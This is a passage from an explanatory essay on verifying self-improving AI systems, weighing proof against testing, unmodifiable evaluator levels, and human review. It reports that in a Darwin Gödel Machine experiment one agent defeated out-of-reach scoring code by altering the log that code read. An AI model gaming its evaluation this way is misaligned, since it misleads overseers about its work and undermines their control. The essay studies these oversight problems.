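This favours proof because, if the axioms are true and the checker works, every rewrite with a valid proof meets the target theorem. The risk of a mistake in the axioms therefore counts only once, whereas each newly tested program can fail in its own untested way. But a mistake in the axioms can affect every rewrite, and a suggester that searches for proofs 1,000 times has 1,000 chances to find one that relies on the mistake.

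The risk can also change from one rewrite to the next. If each successor is a better judge than the last and halves the chance of the next mistake, the chances never add up to more than one in 500, so even an endless series of rewrites would have a probability of about 0.998 of containing no mistakes. Successors could also become worse judges, for example because each is harder to understand than the one before. A bad rewrite might damage the part of the program that checks later ones. This would not change the figure of 0.37, which already counts one bad rewrite as a failure, but it would make the failure harder to repair.

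Many mistakes can be reversed, which the calculation doesn't account for. The agent can tolerate a higher error rate if somebody notices a bad rewrite in time and restores the old version. An archive of earlier versions, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, helps only if the mistake is visible and the damage is confined to the software.

### A level that never changes

If the danger is that a program can alter the part of itself that judges it, a designer could make that part unmodifiable. A reader of Demski's research plans suggested allowing the learning algorithm a fixed top level, general enough for the AI underneath to become very powerful. Arguing that such a system will have desirable properties might be easier than proving the same of a system that can change every part of itself.

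By then Demski had lost interest in approaches based on Löb's theorem and preferred probabilistic results about the whole system to proofs about every action. He was still sceptical of the suggestion. If we don't know what algorithm the system has learned, we can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. Knowing what the system would eventually converge to isn't enough either, because an interesting learning system would take too long to get there.

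Schmidhuber rejects unmodifiable software for performance reasons. A search method that cannot change can never reduce its enormous constant factors, and he says his optimality theorem depends on all of the software being modifiable.

Both systems that rely on testing have a fixed outer level that runs the tests and normally chooses the parents. In a side experiment in *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite the method for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for purely random choice and 0.532 for the method people had designed, though these differences could be due to chance. Keeping the outer level fixed therefore did not obviously hold the system back, at least at this scale.

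It also did not guarantee an accurate result. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* paper suggests that an unmodifiable part could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it if necessary. But in the experiment with the markers, the scoring code was already out of the agents' reach, and one agent still defeated it by changing the log that the code read. An unmodifiable evaluator also needs unmodifiable sources of information, which in a greenhouse include sensors, cables and a network connection. Because an embedded agent's evaluator and its sources are part of the physical world, even a leaking pipe can alter parts that were meant to be unmodifiable.

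People currently provide much of the outer level. Anthropic (2026) says that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Human reviewers can notice a missing marker or a disconnected sensor that no test was designed to detect. But they need time to read each change, and Zhang and colleagues warn that self-improving systems could change faster than people can audit them.
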